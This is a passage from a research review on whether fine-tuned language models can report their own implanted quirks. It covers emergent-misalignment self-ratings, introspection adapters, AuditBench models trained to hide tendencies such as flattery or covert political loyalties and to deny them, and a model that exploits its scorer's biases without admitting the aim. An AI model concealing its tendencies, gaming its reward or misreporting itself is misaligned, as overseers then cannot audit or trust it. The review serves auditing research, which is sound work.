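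The models' self-reports were less accurate in the recovery stage. In the trivia models, average harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, while self-rated misalignment fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The original models had scored about 0.07 for harmfulness. The two smaller trivia models in particular described themselves as mostly recovered while still giving harmful answers.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that how well a model's self-description matches its behavior also depends on the training data. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples, showed each resulting model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI, and asked which it resembled more. They measured harmfulness by counting the questions that drew at least one harmful response in ten tries.

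| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |

Models in the bottom three rows also tended not to recognize their worst output as their own. When asked to pick its own response from a pair, the insecure-code model was correct 97% of the time if its response was harmless but only 14% if it was very harmful.

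The accurate self-reports in the top row may not reflect self-knowledge either. Weckauff and colleagues point out that if fine-tuning makes a model play a malicious character, the model will call itself malicious because the character would. In their preliminary analysis, harmful behavior and self-assessment corresponded to nearly unrelated directions in the models' internal activity, which would explain how training could change one without changing the other much.

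### Models that don't volunteer their quirk

Most fine-tuned models don't describe their quirks when asked an open question, such as whether anything about their behavior is unusual. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained many different quirks into Qwen3 models of three sizes, and fewer than 10% of the models' answers named the right quirk. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The questions in the risk experiments were much easier because they named the topic, so the model only had to say whether it favored or avoided risk.

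Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, suggest that models describe themselves with stock claims, such as being helpful and harmless, because post-training has heavily reinforced those claims. Brief fine-tuning may change what a model does but be too weak to replace its usual description of itself. This fits the generic self-descriptions in Blandfort and Pawar's study of ordinary tendencies.

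### An add-on that elicits reports

Shenoy and colleagues tried to train models to report their quirks. They made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known quirk, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then attached one adapter, a small set of extra weights, to each copy in turn and adjusted the adapter until the copy described its own quirk. Further training rewarded accurate reports over invented ones. The finished adapter can be attached to a new model derived from Llama 3.3 70B, including one with a quirk that was not used in training.

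The hardest test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden tendencies, such as flattery or covert political loyalties, and to deny them. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 correctly named their tendency at least once. An AI investigator allowed ten guesses per model succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

Very small adapters also worked. On Qwen3 14B, adding a single constant vector at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter draws out information the model already has rather than teaching it a new skill. If so, models sometimes fail to report a quirk even though they have the information to do so. The researchers leave open whether the reports count as introspection, since the adapter may have learned to translate traces of fine-tuning into words.

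A model can describe its habits correctly without identifying the aim behind them. One model had learned habits that exploit the biases of the system that scored it during training. With the adapter, it reported 16 of 52 such habits, compared with two without it, but it never reported that it was trying to get high scores.

False reports are a more serious problem. When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to models without the quirks it had been trained on, the models often reported those quirks anyway. This was especially common with the original Llama model, which had no implanted quirk.

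### From 1.00 to 0.00

Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the adapter method on eight versions of Qwen3 14B, seven with a hidden behavior and one without. They asked each model 100 general questions about itself, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers named the behavior.

The adapter's success rate ranged from 0.00 to 1.00 and was hard to predict. It always worked on a model that slipped French phrases into English replies, but never on one that switched entirely to French after a hidden cue. Changing only the technical settings used to implant the French phrases cut the success rate from 1.00 to 0.10. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model would have no way to tell whether the adapter would work on it.

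On the two behaviors where the adapter got almost no correct reports, at least 99% of the answers confidently described some other quirk, so the failure would not show up as missing answers. Across all eight models, 59% of answers confidently described the wrong quirk.

Kutsyk and Zieliński's alternative is to train a new adapter for each model they examine, using that model's fine-tuning data. They measure how the model's internal activity on this data differs from its activity on ordinary prompts, then train the adapter to keep that difference active while the model talks about itself. The average success rate was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for the general adapter, and invented quirks fell to 29% of answers. When independent raters checked the labels, the reduction in invented quirks was smaller, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7.

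Because this method uses the training data, its reports might describe the data instead of the model. To check, Kutsyk and Zieliński applied it at five points during the training of the model that switches to French. The success rate was at most 0.08 while the model had barely learned the behavior and exceeded 0.50 once the model had learned it, so the reports depended on what the model had learned.

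With both methods, models often named the right behavior but invented the condition that triggers it. For example, a model that sometimes switches to French might wrongly report that it does so when a user greets it in Spanish. Someone who tested that greeting and saw nothing unusual could then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't switch to French at all.

### Training a model on its own record

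Adapters help a model describe something researchers added to it. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned each of four models on a record of its own behavior to try to teach it about a tendency it already had.

They chose the tendency to say yes. Their questions asked whether the model would do or believe something, and "yes" affirmed the behavior in some of them while "no" affirmed it in others. The measure is:

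gap = share of affirming answers when "yes" affirms − share when "no" affirms

A model that answers based only on content has a gap of zero. The models' gaps were barely correlated with one another, so a description of the typical model would be little use in predicting them. Blandfort and Pawar trained each model to predict, from sample questions, how many of 100 similar ones it would answer with "yes", using its own measured rate as the correct answer. They then tested it on 40 categories of question left out of training and measured its behavior again.

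| Model | Before training: prediction and behavior | After: prediction and new behavior | After: prediction and old behavior | Average change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |

All four models became better at predicting themselves, but the training also changed how they answered, as the last column shows. The same weights produce a model's answers and its predictions about them, so training that improves the predictions can also change the answers.

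Training a model to report its tendencies may also change them, making the reports inaccurate. Suppose a model gives in to users on 40% of law questions and 10% of physics questions, and fine-tuning teaches it to report exactly those rates. If the fine-tuning also changes the rates to 20% and 15%, the model's reports will be off by 20 points on law and 5 on physics. Training it on the new rates could shift its behavior again. The process succeeds only if it reaches a fixed point, where learning to report the rates no longer changes them.

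Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a fine-tuned model partly describes its behavior before fine-tuning, and they consider Llama the clearest case because its behavior changed most. The correlations fit this conclusion better for Qwen, whose predictions correlated more strongly with its old behavior than with its new behavior. Llama's predictions correlated more strongly with its new behavior, although it could still have ranked the categories correctly while reporting outdated rates.

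The improvement was also consistent only on DiscrimEval, the test of demographic bias, and not on exam accuracy or sycophancy. On DiscrimEval, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.41. But the cross-model mean, which doesn't use Gemma's self-reports, also improved by 0.12, because training had made Gemma's behavior more typical. That leaves a gain of 0.29 that might be specific to Gemma. The other three models gained between 0.07 and 0.14. On sycophancy, the correlation fell from −0.11 to −0.34 for Gemma and rose from 0.06 to 0.29 for DeepSeek.

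*Would this change your answer?* found broader gains from training two small models on a different kind of record, which showed how changes to a prompt affected their answers. The models then predicted these effects better, even on prompts from a new source. Another model learned just as much from the same record, so a company could get the same benefit by giving the record to any capable model, without risking changes to the behavior it wanted to describe.

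### How far implanted quirks stand in for ordinary tendencies

Implanted quirks answer the main objection to self-report studies, which is that models may only be repeating general beliefs about how assistants behave. When a model trained on risky choices calls itself risk-seeking and an otherwise identical model trained on safe choices calls itself cautious, shared beliefs can't explain both answers. Plunkett and colleagues' experiments with random preference weights provide the same kind of evidence in much finer detail. These experiments establish that training on behavior alone can change a model's self-description in the right direction.

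It is less clear that the training behind ordinary tendencies does the same. An implanted quirk is usually the last thing a model learned, whereas a habit such as giving in to users may have formed over several stages and been followed by more training. Shenoy and colleagues have the most direct evidence. When they added one of two quirks after training an adapter, the model named it in 22% or 26% of answers, depending on the quirk. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when the quirk was already in the model from which they built the adapter. Part of the drop may be due to the adapter, which had learned to report how a model differs from its starting point.

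Implanted quirks also tend to be strong. Both the Qwen3 model with random preferences and the model that switched to French gave accurate reports only once they had learned the behavior well. A mild tendency, such as giving in slightly more often on law than on physics, might never be strong enough for a model to report it accurately.

Most quirks are also easy to put into words because of how researchers make them. Shenoy and colleagues usually wrote a description of the behavior, had a model follow it to produce examples, and trained another copy on those examples. Each of these quirks has a one-sentence description by design, unlike a rate that varies across dozens of subjects. The random weights are a partial exception, since each is a number that no stock phrase conveys, but the question still named the five attributes for the model.

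The training method may also matter. Kutsyk and Zieliński implanted all their quirks by having models imitate examples. They note that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers, can also produce harmful tendencies, but they did not test whether models can report those equally well. Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that make it a poor stand-in for ordinary models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should check that a model with an implanted behavior is still about as capable as the original, and notes that several well-known studies reported only how often the behavior appeared.

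These differences mostly make implanted quirks easier to report than ordinary tendencies, so a success shows that accurate self-report is possible under favorable conditions, while a failure is stronger evidence about ordinary tendencies unless the researchers also trained the model to deny the quirk. To make implanted quirks more like ordinary tendencies, researchers could implant a mild one early in post-training, continue with the usual stages, and ask the model about it after each stage. If the model reported the quirk less often but still showed it, the positive results so far would apply mainly to the tendencies a model had learned most recently.
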